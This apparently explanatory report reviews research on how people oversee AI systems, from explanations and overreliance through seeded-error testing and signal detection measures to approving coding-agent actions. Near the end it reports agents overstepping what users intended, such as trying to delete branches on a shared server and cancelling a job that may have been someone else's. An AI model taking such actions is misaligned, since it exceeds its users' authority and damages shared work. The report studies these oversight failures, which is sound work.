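*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment on the effects of explanations. The researchers asked 240 people with some experience of buying used cars to judge whether the asking prices in 16 real advertisements were reasonable. GPT-5.1, a language model, gave advice on each advertisement, and the researchers chose the set so that exactly 75% of this advice was right. Some participants saw only the advice. Others also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts (one based on the photographs and one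 on the technical details), or both.

Explanations improved decisions by about three percentage points. When the advice was right, people followed it 74.6% of the time with an explanation and 69.9% without one. When the advice was wrong, they overrode it 37.7% of the time with an explanation and 40.0% without one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. People gained by agreeing more often with advice that was usually right, but they got no better at noticing when it was wrong.

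The pattern is clearest when the barest screen is compared with the fullest. People with the fullest screen accepted 9.6 percentage points more of the right advice and overrode 8.4 points less of the wrong advice, almost as if they had accepted more advice whether or not it was right. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same change in behaviour would have left their decisions about as good as before.

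Participants were especially likely to follow the AI's advice when they saw the photo verdict and the technical verdict agree. This agreement was no evidence that the advice was sound, because Mishra and colleagues had arranged for the AI to be right 75% of the time whether the two verdicts agreed or not. Seeing the verdicts conflict might have prompted a closer look, but participants behaved as if they hadn't seen the conflict.

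*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar imbalance. Participants who saw explanations written by a language model agreed with 84.2% of the AI's correct predictions but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. Those who saw the AI's estimated probabilities corrected 37.5%. The differences between displays fell just short of statistical significance, so they do not establish that explanations made people worse. However, the explanations showed no sign of improving accuracy over the prediction alone.

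Explanations can help when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. It also cites work in which people found a data analysis easier to verify when the AI broke it into editable steps and assumptions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), some participants found the AI's errors by comparing its explanation with the evidence.

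Suppose the loan system explains a rejection as "income too low for the amount requested". This is true of last year's income and sounds sensible, so the officer has no reason to doubt it. If the explanation instead read "income taken from last year's tax return", with a link to the newest payslip, the officer would know where to look for a mistake and could find it in ten seconds.

### Records the score left out

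Reviewers are in a stronger position if they have information the system lacks. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied this at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, based on how likely the children are to be the subject of another report or to end up in care. If the predicted risk of care was high enough, the tool marked the case for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to turn it down.

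The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had calculated some scores from incorrect information. Most of these scores were close to what they should have been, but some were far off. It would have been unethical to give workers wrong scores about real children as an experiment, but the fault had done so by accident, and the researchers could calculate the correct scores afterwards.

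The hotline workers did take the tool into account. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have marked as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But they often went against the score when it was wrong. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. Social workers then visited the investigated families and opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. The hotline workers had apparently recognised families who needed help, rather than just guessing the corrected score.

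The reviewers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases marked as mandatory only because of the fault, compared with 66% of all cases marked as mandatory, a real but modest difference. Below the highest scores, there was no comparable sign that they noticed overestimates.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers had heard the call, which the tool had not used. They also had access to the county's records, which still held the correct history, and time to check them. Many had learned to read those records before there was a score to rely on. The researchers couldn't vary any of these conditions, so they don't know which mattered most.

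The tool displayed only a number, without explaining it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that an explanation could have made review better or worse. If the screen had listed the figures behind the score, workers might have noticed the zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

The study predates 2025 and concerns a plain statistical score, so it can't show how workers would treat a fluent summary from a language model. In the used-car experiment, people and the AI judged the same advertisement, and more than two-thirds of overrides replaced right advice with a wrong answer. Workers in Allegheny County, by contrast, had a second source of information, and they were often right to depart from the score. For the loan office, this suggests that giving officers the payslips may help more than explaining the score better.

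### When only disagreement needs a reason

Even when a reviewer notices an error, some systems make it harder to act on it than to let it pass. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what officials should do next in immigration cases. According to Privacy International, a campaign group that studied disclosed documents about the tool, officials have to explain themselves if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it. Training materials mention recommendations on deportation, bail conditions and the scheme under which EU citizens can stay in the UK.

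Privacy International submitted its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* to the ICO on 18 August 2025. It covers IPIC and a tool for reviewing electronic monitoring. Computer Weekly reports that in the 94-page submission, Privacy International objects to "design nudges" that encourage case workers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny.

The Home Office describes IPIC differently, saying in a statement quoted by the ICO that the tool provides "recommendations only", which a member of staff considers and can accept or reject. The tool applies business rules to find and prioritise cases, and the Home Office says it involves no profiling and is not an automated decision-making tool. The Home Office adds that "there are no targets on levels of accept and rejects".

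Both accounts could be accurate. Officials may be free to reject any recommendation and still find it quicker to accept. If an official handles 400 recommendations and spends two minutes explaining each rejection, rejecting one in ten adds 80 minutes of work that accepting them all would avoid. That extra work can influence a tired official even if no manager sets a target.

Asking for an explanation creates a record that could help someone improve the tool, and it may discourage careless overrides, which were common in the used-car experiment. The extra effort doesn't necessarily stop reviewers from overriding the tool. Allegheny County's workers needed a supervisor's approval to turn down cases marked as mandatory, and they still turned down a third of them. Perhaps they had better evidence than an immigration official usually has, or more approachable supervisors.

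The rule on explanations therefore doesn't prove that officials approve IPIC's recommendations without thinking. The Home Office could measure the rule's effect by asking some officials to explain only rejections, others to explain both approvals and rejections, and the rest to explain neither, then checking a sample of the decisions.

Asking for a reason whether reviewers accept or change a recommendation would remove the imbalance, but people who have to justify hundreds of acceptances will soon start pasting in the same sentence. A small factual question might work better. For example, the system could ask the loan officer to enter the date of the applicant's latest payslip before confirming or changing any recommendation. Both choices would then take equal effort, and an officer who wanted to answer truthfully would have to open the file.

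### Skill and attention that fade

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. As Mitchell and colleagues restate it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation fade. The operator is then least prepared when the system fails and someone has to step in.

At the loan office, the system might handle ordinary applications so well that officers stop making their own assessments. But officers learn what a sound borrower looks like by assessing ordinary applications. After five years, they would have had hardly any of this practice, and new hires would have had none, but the office would still expect them to catch the unusual applications that the system gets wrong.

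Rare errors also make the work dull. If the system gets one application in 200 wrong, an officer who approves everything without reading it will be right 99.5% of the time, and nothing in an ordinary week will teach that officer to be more careful. As the system becomes more accurate, reviewers have less reason to expect errors and may catch a smaller share of them.

Mitchell and colleagues make the strong claim that oversight itself "degrades the overseer", but the evidence for it is still indirect. Much of the research they cite concerns people who use AI for their own work, such as writing essays or code, rather than people whose job is to check AI. The worry is still reasonable, and the child-welfare study is consistent with it, since many of those workers had learned the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether workers who started after the tool arrived would do as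 well, but they couldn't tell from their data.

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for fading skill that are mostly up to the employer. Staff could regularly do the underlying task without AI, alternate between assisted and unassisted work, and take enforced breaks. They could also work in shifts on long or risky tasks. Mitchell and colleagues draw these ideas from research on automation and don't test them on people who review AI. The remedies also cost money, because an officer who spends one day in ten assessing loans without the score will clear fewer files that day.

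### Eight tutors and an uncertain effect

Most experiments on reviewers last about an hour, which is too short for boredom to become a serious problem. Faas and colleagues spent three months studying statistics tutors who checked an AI learning assistant's conversations. One researcher sat in on the tutors' weekly meetings. The team also ran workshops after six and twelve weeks and handed out four questionnaires.

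By the first workshop, tutors were calling the work "boring", "tedious" and "tiring", though the workload was manageable. One tutor said the problem was that it took time "for the wrong reasons", not how much time it took. Tutors saw their job as helping students, and they couldn't tell whether reading old conversations helped any of them.

In week nine, the researchers introduced six changes, which included revising the assistant's instructions.

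| Change | What it let tutors do or see | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Choose which conversations to review, for example by length | Tutors valued the control and found the work less monotonous |
| Peer sharing | Show a conversation to the other tutors with a comment | Gave tutors a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Read comments on their own feedback | Helped, but tutors wanted comments more often |
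| Save for later | Set a conversation aside | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to collect cases to talk over with others |
| Student messaging | Write to the student about a mistake | Some tutors felt they could intervene more precisely, but students couldn't reply |
| Revised assistant | See the assistant give shorter explanations and less revealing hints, based on tutors' earlier feedback | Made the purpose of the work clearer, but it happened only once |

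After the changes, seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery, and the other reported no change. But seven of the eight tutors rated the work's connection to other people the same as before or lower, even though they praised the sharing feature. Faas et al. suspect that having some contact with colleagues made tutors notice how little they had with students.

The tutors still doubted whether their work had any effect, partly because their feedback reached the assistant only in that single revision. The lecturer wanted to check the feedback's quality before letting it change what students saw. A tutor could write a careful comment on Monday and see the same mistake the following Monday. A better inbox couldn't have fixed this, because for most of the term there was no effect to show.

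The other reason was that nobody had settled what the assistant was supposed to do. Tutors disagreed, for example, about whether it should give a struggling student a strong hint or hold back. One noticed that they had objected to something in one conversation and to its opposite in another. Several asked for common guidance. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can display a standard or help people discuss one, but someone responsible for the assistant has to choose it. Without that choice, it is unclear what reviewers should count as an error.

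Some tutors found the work more rewarding because they enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers. Faas and colleagues are wary of designing for this, because a reviewer who learns the subject from the system may lose some of the independence needed to judge it.

The study is small and has no comparison group. Tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, at a busy time of term. The study measured how they experienced the work. Reviewers who feel more engaged may well catch more errors, but the study did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught.

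### What a better screen can't supply

Gaube and colleagues divide the conditions for effective oversight into human factors such as knowledge and motivation, technical factors such as the interface, and organisational factors such as time and clear responsibilities. The interface is often the easiest to change, since an office can buy a new one without hiring anyone. Sorting the causes of missed errors by what each remedy needs shows how much a new interface could help the loan office.

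| Why the error gets through | What the screen can do | What the office has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| The system's answer comes first | Hide the answer until the officer has decided | Time to reach a decision on each file |
| The explanation is persuasive | Link each reason to a document the officer can check quickly | Officers who know the work well enough to judge the document |
| The score lacks a relevant fact | Put the file next to the score | Up-to-date records, and permission to rely on them |
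| Only disagreement takes effort | Ask the same question whichever answer the officer gives | Authority to override, and managers who don't punish it |
| Errors are rare and the work is dull | Let officers choose and group files | Breaks, varied work and practice without the score |
| Nobody knows whether overrides matter | Show officers what changed because of them | Someone who sets the standard and acts on what officers report |

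Changes to the interface can largely fix the imbalance between agreeing and disagreeing, and can fix explanations that give the officer nothing to check. These changes are cheap, so they are good places to start. Hiding the AI's answer at first is also a simple software change, but it only works if officers have time to think before they see the answer. Interface changes can do little about dull work and fading skill beyond making the day more pleasant.

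Time is the hardest of these to design around. At five minutes each, four hundred files take more than 33 hours, a full day's work for at least four officers. An office with only one officer would still send most of the files out unread, even with the best screen in this table. It would have to hire more officers, or review only the files where a person is most likely to find an error and tell the other applicants that a system made the decision.

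## How can the quality of human review be measured?

After an office hires more officers or buys a better screen, it can tell whether its reviewers catch more errors only if someone knows which of the system's recommendations were wrong. The office probably already records how often officers override the system and how long they take, but neither figure measures how many errors they catch.

### Three levels of success

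An office should choose what to measure based on what it wants oversight to achieve. Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of effectiveness (handover, error detection and synergy), and each needs its own test.

When an AI system hands control to a person, that person needs to understand the situation well enough to take over safely. A test could make the system fail without warning, then record whether the person noticed, how long they took and whether their own decisions were sound. Checking that the screen has a takeover button isn't enough. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call it an error to treat "an available takeover button as proof of effective control".

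According to Gaube and colleagues, how well an overseer detects errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how able the overseer is and whether the available interventions work. Testing error detection requires outputs already known to be wrong.

Synergy requires person and system together to outperform either alone, so testing it takes three results: the system's, the person's and the pair's.

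An experiment from November 2026 shows how much the choice of level matters. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers reduced the system's accuracy from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50% and finally zero. Half the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's.

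Participants were right 81% of the time in the first block, which was worse than the AI alone, and only 58% of the time in the last. The answers people gave before seeing the AI's advice did not get significantly worse, so the drop came from the advice. Deciding first did not protect participants. In the last block, those who decided first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

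Schlicker and colleagues suggest two ways to define successful oversight: people with AI should do better than the AI alone, or they should do no worse than people alone. In the last three blocks, the participants met the first definition but not the second. It is easy to do better than an AI that is always wrong, so an office that used only the first definition could consider its oversight successful even while the system was making its staff perform worse.

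Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly. Participants had corrected many individual errors without realising that the system was failing. A reviewer can therefore detect errors fairly well and still never think of switching the system off.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse error detection with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence. The theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity (how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones) from their response bias (how readily they report an error given the evidence they see).

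Suppose a loan officer reads each file and becomes more or less suspicious of the system's recommendation. Wrong recommendations arouse more suspicion on average, but some look sensible, and some right ones look odd. The officer overrides the system whenever suspicion passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, the officer catches more errors but also overrides more right recommendations. Sensitivity is the distance between the average suspicion aroused by wrong recommendations and the average aroused by right ones, and it stays the same wherever the officer sets the threshold.

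The measure of sensitivity, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", combines the catch rate *H* and the false override rate *F*:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

The function *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. An officer who overrides 84% of wrong recommendations and 16% of right ones therefore has a *d′* of about 2. An officer who overrides both kinds equally often has a *d′* of 0, because the overrides are unrelated to whether the recommendation is right.

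The formula assumes that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width. It also gives no usable value when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, so analysts usually adjust the count by half a case.

Measuring review quality requires both the catch rate and the rate of mistaken overrides. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, every AI answer was wrong, so the participants' 58% accuracy was also their catch rate. The block had no right answers for them to override by mistake, so their sensitivity can't be calculated from it, and a participant who rejected every answer would have scored 100%.

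### Two reviewers who both override 5%

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no loan recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. Reviewers A and B each check all 1,000 and override 50.

| | No review | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 0 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 0 of 950 | 45 of 950 | 10 of 950 |
| Override rate | 0% | 5% | 5% |
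| Catch rate, *H* | 0% | 10% | 80% |
| False override rate, *F* | 0% | 4.7% | 1.1% |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | Not applicable | 0.39 | 3.15 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 50 | 90 | 20 |

For A, *z*(*H*) is −1.28 and *z*(*F*) is −1.67, a difference of 0.39. For B, the figures are 0.84 and −2.31, a difference of 3.15.

The office would be better off without reviewer A, who misses 45 errors and adds 45 new ones, leaving 90 wrong decisions. Overriding 50 files chosen at random would leave 95 on average, so A's reading achieves almost nothing. Such weak performance is realistic. By the same formula, participants in the used-car experiment had a *d′* of only about 0.3, whether or not they saw explanations.

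Telling A to override more often would be a bad way to catch more errors. With the same sensitivity, A would have to override about 67% of the right recommendations, or some 640 sound decisions, to catch 80% of errors. A needs better evidence, more training or reassignment to other work.

By lowering the threshold, B could catch 45 errors instead of 40, but would also make about 29 false overrides instead of 10. Total wrong decisions would rise from 20 to 34, though the office might still prefer this if a missed error does much more harm than a false override.

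The same distinction helps explain why a reviewer gets worse during a long shift. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) uses signal detection theory to study this kind of decline. A tired officer's catch rate may fall because wrong files no longer stand out, or because the officer has become more reluctant to override anything. If false overrides also fall, reluctance is the more likely explanation.

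### Overrides, minutes and reasons

Most offices don't know *H* or *F*, so they use what their software records. The override rate is the easiest figure to get, but it can be very misleading, as A and B show.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, proposes comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate. According to the paper, someone who never overrides a system with a known error rate above zero "is not reviewing". That is a fair conclusion over 1,000 files with 50 errors. But there is a 36% chance that 20 files from the same system contain no errors, in which case a careful officer would have nothing to override. Reviewer A also gets a perfect result on this comparison, because A overrides 5% of recommendations and the system gets 5% wrong.

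Time per case is useful mainly for showing that no real review took place, as with the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each claim. A long review time is weak evidence of a careful review, and an average can hide rushed ones. A hiring manager who spends five minutes on each of 60 candidates rated green and two seconds on each of 40 rated red has a median review time of five minutes. If the employer sets a minimum time, the manager can wait before clicking.

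Written reasons can be more informative. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends that people justify high-stakes decisions in their own words. A reason such as "income confirmed by the March payslip" suggests that the officer opened the payslip, while "agree with assessment" could be written without reading anything. But officers can paste in old reasons or ask a language model to write new ones, and even an honest reason may be one the officer thought of after deciding.

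Review quality is easier to measure if the officer records a judgment before seeing the system's answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests tracking how many decisions have such a record and how often the person and the system disagree. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting both corrections and changes from correct to incorrect. This would show when an officer abandons a correct judgment to follow the system's wrong answer. But the office can only classify these changes if it knows the right answer.

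### Planting errors

One way to measure the quality of review is to use seeded cases, which are test cases with a known right answer. For example, a loan office could take an application it knows to be sound, show the officer a recommendation to reject it, and see whether the officer overrides the recommendation. If the officer doesn't, someone must stop the rejection letter from being sent.

Airport security has long used seeded cases. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses software that adds pictures of guns and explosives to X-ray images of passengers' real bags. TSA's *Threat Image Projection* says the software is meant to keep officers attentive, evaluate them individually and shape their training. *Covert Testing*, another TSA page, describes tens of thousands of images that can appear at random in any carry-on bag, with new threats added regularly.

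Running such a programme is harder than designing it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, examined data for fiscal years 2009 to 2014. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) reports that airports were not sending all their results to the national database, although TSA policy required it. GAO traced this to incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploading, which left the TSA with incomplete scores from a detailed test of its screeners.

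The TSA also runs covert tests, in which people try to get prohibited items through security. GAO (2019) notes that the TSA found deficiencies in its covert testing process in 2015, and that government inspectors found deficiencies in screeners' performance in 2017. Covert tests cover more than reading X-rays, so they don't prove that the image scores were wrong. Still, a good score on one kind of test may not carry over to the whole job.

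A seeded test also needs enough cases. If an officer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 80%, but chance alone could easily have moved it. The usual approximation for a 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.11

A loan officer who catches 40 of 50 planted errors could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 69% to 91%, so a colleague who catches 35 may be just as good. The margin of error is about 11 points either way with 50 planted errors, eight with 100, and five and a half with 200. Research on baggage screening has found that test images give a reliable and valid measure if they are challenging enough and each screener sees about 100 of them. A loan officer who reviews 400 files a day, with an error planted in one file in a hundred, would take 25 working days to see 100.

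Making the errors challenging enough is difficult too. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to test AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in psychology papers, ten in each. The first set was too basic to be a useful test, because the AI models found the errors easily. Making better ones meant deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, so that a careful reviewer would have to notice something missing. The parent's rejection was an error of this kind, because last year's income was accurate but the system had left out the new payslips. If the loan office planted only typing errors in the income field, it wouldn't learn whether its officers noticed omissions.

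Planted errors measure only what share of errors reviewers catch, as *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* acknowledges. An officer who overrides every recommendation would score 100%. To measure false overrides, the office also has to include cases where it knows the system is right.

### When reviewers know about the test

Seeding drafts with errors can change the reviewing behaviour it is supposed to measure. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial drafts that sometimes contained a planted wrong figure. The reviewer could look up the original figures, but its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost. The reviewer checked more when the instructions gave a higher error rate.

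That test involved one AI model and no people, but people may well do the same. If a system gets one file in 200 wrong and the office plants an error in one file in 100, officers' files contain three times as many errors as before. This gives officers more reason to look for errors, so they may catch a larger share during the test than they would without it.

This matters less if the office seeds faults continuously, because officers then stay more alert in their ordinary work too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends seeded faults partly to keep people in the habit of checking. The problem remains if an office seeds faults for one month and publishes the result as its figure for the year.

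Worse, officers may learn to recognise the planted files, perhaps because the invented applicants all have new email addresses or the test files always arrive on Tuesdays. Officers could then catch every planted error and miss most real ones. The TSA's large and changing set of images makes test items harder for screeners to recognise. A loan office has no such library, but it could reuse its own past errors with the names and dates changed. It could also compare the results with the errors found in a second review of real files.

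### Reviewing the reviews

For that second look, the office draws a random sample of finished cases and has someone else decide them again, preferably without seeing the score or the first officer's decision. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes something similar for AI companies. For a random sample of AI-generated work, a company would record what kind of human review it received, which defects people found, how severe they were, and whether the reviewer caught them or missed them and they came to light later.

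A small random sample may not show which reviewer is better. Reviewers A and B each confirmed 950 recommendations, of which 45 were wrong for A and 10 for B. A random sample of 100 confirmations would contain about five missed errors for A and one for B, but chance could make the difference much smaller. Checking all 50 of each reviewer's overrides distinguishes them far better, because 40 of B's were sound and only five of A's were. At five minutes per override, this takes a little over four hours per reviewer.

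An office shouldn't check only overrides, though. An officer who overrode two blatant errors and missed the other 48 would have a perfect record.

The second reviewer may also miss the same errors as the first officer. If neither knows that the system mishandles parental leave, both will confirm the rejection and the office will count the rejection as correct. Later events reveal only some errors, because the lender eventually learns which borrowers failed to repay but never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid.

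### When there is no agreed right answer

Using signal detection requires knowing whether each output was wrong, and in some cases people can't agree on that. Langer and colleagues argue that measuring how well reviewers detect unfairness requires first choosing a standard of fairness. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, add that fairness has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once. The same override could therefore count as correct under one definition and as a false override under another.

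*Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) extends signal detection theory to cases that belong partly to several categories. If experts judged a rejection to be 0.6 wrong and the officer overrode it, the override could count as 0.6 of a catch and 0.4 of a false override. This is better than forcing a borderline case into one category, but experts still have to choose the 0.6, and those with different ideas of fairness would choose different numbers.

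If an office tests its officers only on undisputed applications, their scores will probably overstate their accuracy. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows a similar effect with a language model. Yorke had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into policy topics, using eight versions of the set-up. One version agreed with human coders on 69.6% of the questions. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight versions agreed, that version's accuracy rose to 79.0%, although none of its answers had changed.

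Agreement doesn't prove correctness either. On 191 of the questions, all eight versions agreed with each other but not with the human coders, although the coders may sometimes have been wrong too. Similarly, two officers may agree with each other and with the system when all three have missed the same thing.

### Errors that never reach a reviewer

Even a perfect reviewer can't catch an error in a case they never see. Many organisations have people review only the cases that software flags, and a small change in the software can greatly change how many it flags. Yorke applied one rule to all eight versions, flagging any answer with a score below 0.99 for human review. Depending on the version, the rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of the answers, or about 11 to 490 questions. No one reviewed the flagged answers, so the study doesn't show what reviewers would have caught.

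The share of all errors that reviewers catch is the share that reaches them multiplied by their catch rate for those errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in the main US food-assistance programme, assumes that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors among the flagged cases. Reviewers therefore correct 64% of detectable errors.

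The simulation also varied the share of flagged errors that reviewers corrected. When they corrected 60% and looked only at flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors. When they corrected 100%, 21 did. When they corrected 60% but ordinary review was added, which can find errors in unflagged cases, 24 did. These results come from a model, not real offices, but they suggest that sending reviewers a better selection of cases can matter more than making them better at reviewing.

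At the AI company Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week and people review about 50 of them, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). An office could learn almost nothing about the rest from the catch rate on those 50. It should therefore plant some of its seeded cases before software decides what to flag, and count any that never reach a reviewer as misses.

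### Does a good score mean a good exchange?

A catch rate measures the outcome of the exchange between reviewer and system. Interactivity, the quality of that exchange, is harder to measure. One officer might catch an error by comparing the score with the applicant's payslips, while another might catch it because the applicant is a neighbour. The catch rate would count both equally, but only the first officer would be likely to catch a similar error again.

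An officer's *d′* also depends on the screen, the files and the kinds of error the system makes, so an officer with a *d′* of 3 on one system might have a *d′* of 1 after an update. The office can learn something about the exchange by changing one of these at a time. If the same officers catch more errors of equal difficulty on the evidence screen than on the slider screen, without more false overrides, the exchange has probably improved. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends regularly testing how many planted errors reviewers catch unaided. If an officer does better with the documents alone than with the system's answer on the screen, the exchange is making the officer's judgment worse, as it did for the participants in the heart-sound experiment.

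Langer and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that such experiments take considerable resources and expertise, that the results may not apply in other settings, and that it is unclear how often to repeat them as systems and staff change. Looking closely at a few misses takes fewer resources. Gaube and colleagues list three conditions for successful monitoring and two for successful intervention, and an office could check each condition after an officer confirms a planted rejection like the parent's.

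| Condition | What may have gone wrong | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The information is available | The new payslips weren't in the file | Open the file |
| The reviewer notices it | The officer never looked at the payslips | Check which documents the officer opened, then ask |
| The reviewer interprets it correctly | The officer took the higher income for a one-off bonus | Ask the officer to talk through the case |
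| The reviewer is able to act | The officer saw the error but feared a reprimand | Ask in confidence, and see how managers treated earlier overrides |
| The intervention is feasible | Overriding took ten minutes and 300 files were waiting | Time an override on a normal working day |

All five misses would lower the catch rate by the same amount, but only the second and third directly concern how the officer engaged with the evidence. A better screen might help with those two. An officer who recognised the error and let it through anyway had already done the hard part of the review, so a course on automation bias would waste the office's money.

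## Can people oversee AI agents by approving their actions?

The loan officer reviews one recommendation at a time. An AI agent uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, so the person overseeing it may face dozens of small decisions before there is a result to check. Most of the evidence on how people handle this comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer.

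Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, usually asks for approval. The agent shows the user the command or edit it proposes, and can't go ahead until the user allows it. If the user does, the agent carries out the step, reads the result and proposes another. If the user refuses, the agent has to find another way or wait for new instructions. Claude Code worked this way by default until August 2026.

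### What a single step doesn't show

Suppose a developer at the loan office asks an agent to remove duplicate applications from the database. The agent inspects the database, writes a script that keeps only the oldest application from each person, and asks to run it. The developer sees only the command "python3 remove_duplicates.py" and the options to allow or refuse it. But the parent who returned from leave has applied twice, the second time with new payslips, and the script would delete the second application.

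Nothing about that line looks wrong. To refuse it for a good reason, the developer would need to know:

- what the script does, which means opening it
- whether it will run on the live database or on a test copy
- whether the agent's idea of a duplicate matches the developer's
- whether anyone could restore the deleted records.

Software practitioners consider much the same things when they have the information. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 of them and surveyed another 115. Their decisions depended on the scope and risk of an action, whether it fitted the task, where the agent was running and how familiar they were with it. They understood what they could see, such as changed files, better than what the agent did with their data out of view.

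Most prompts show very little of this. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the typical prompt in commercial products is a raw command on a single line. Plans and "diffs", which mark the lines an edit would add or remove, show the user much more, but products rarely use them for commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives a real example. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but anyone who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains.

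Some of the information exists only in the user's head. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, a user asked the agent to cancel a job, and the agent picked the job with the closest name, which could have belonged to someone else. In such cases the user has an advantage as a reviewer, like the officer with the payslips, but only if they notice that the command goes further than they intended.

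### How seventeen developers oversee agents

In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents at work (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). Twelve of the developers, like the researchers, worked at Microsoft.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started work. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and worked out plans with it, often splitting a large task into pieces small enough to test separately. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because small tasks finished quickly. Correcting an agent midway could also be futile, and one developer found it better to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

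The developers talked most about reviewing the finished work. One read and approved every line because colleagues would later make decisions that relied on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The developers found review difficult because they hadn't written the code. They also had to reread everything whenever the agent fixed a problem, because it might have changed something else.

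To keep up, they used four shortcuts, each of which could miss the mistake in the loan database.

| Shortcut | How it could miss the deleted application |
|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as a record of what it did | The plan says "remove duplicates", which is what the developer asked for |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | No test includes a person with two genuine applications |
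| Skim the output and the agent's summary | "Removed 212 duplicates" looks plausible |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The developer doesn't know why a borrower would apply twice |

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody could follow everything an agent does. Their interviews show that skilled people use the shortcuts, but don't measure how many errors get through as a result. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks and worked mostly at well-resourced firms, so longer tasks may be harder to oversee than the study found.

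An experiment supports the worry about passing tests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed automatic checks, and sometimes had a defect that the checks didn't detect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, either because they ran only generic checks or because they misread evidence of the defect.

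A user can interact with an AI at length with very little interactivity. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said that even a long exchange could be mindless if it consisted mostly of answers like "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this".

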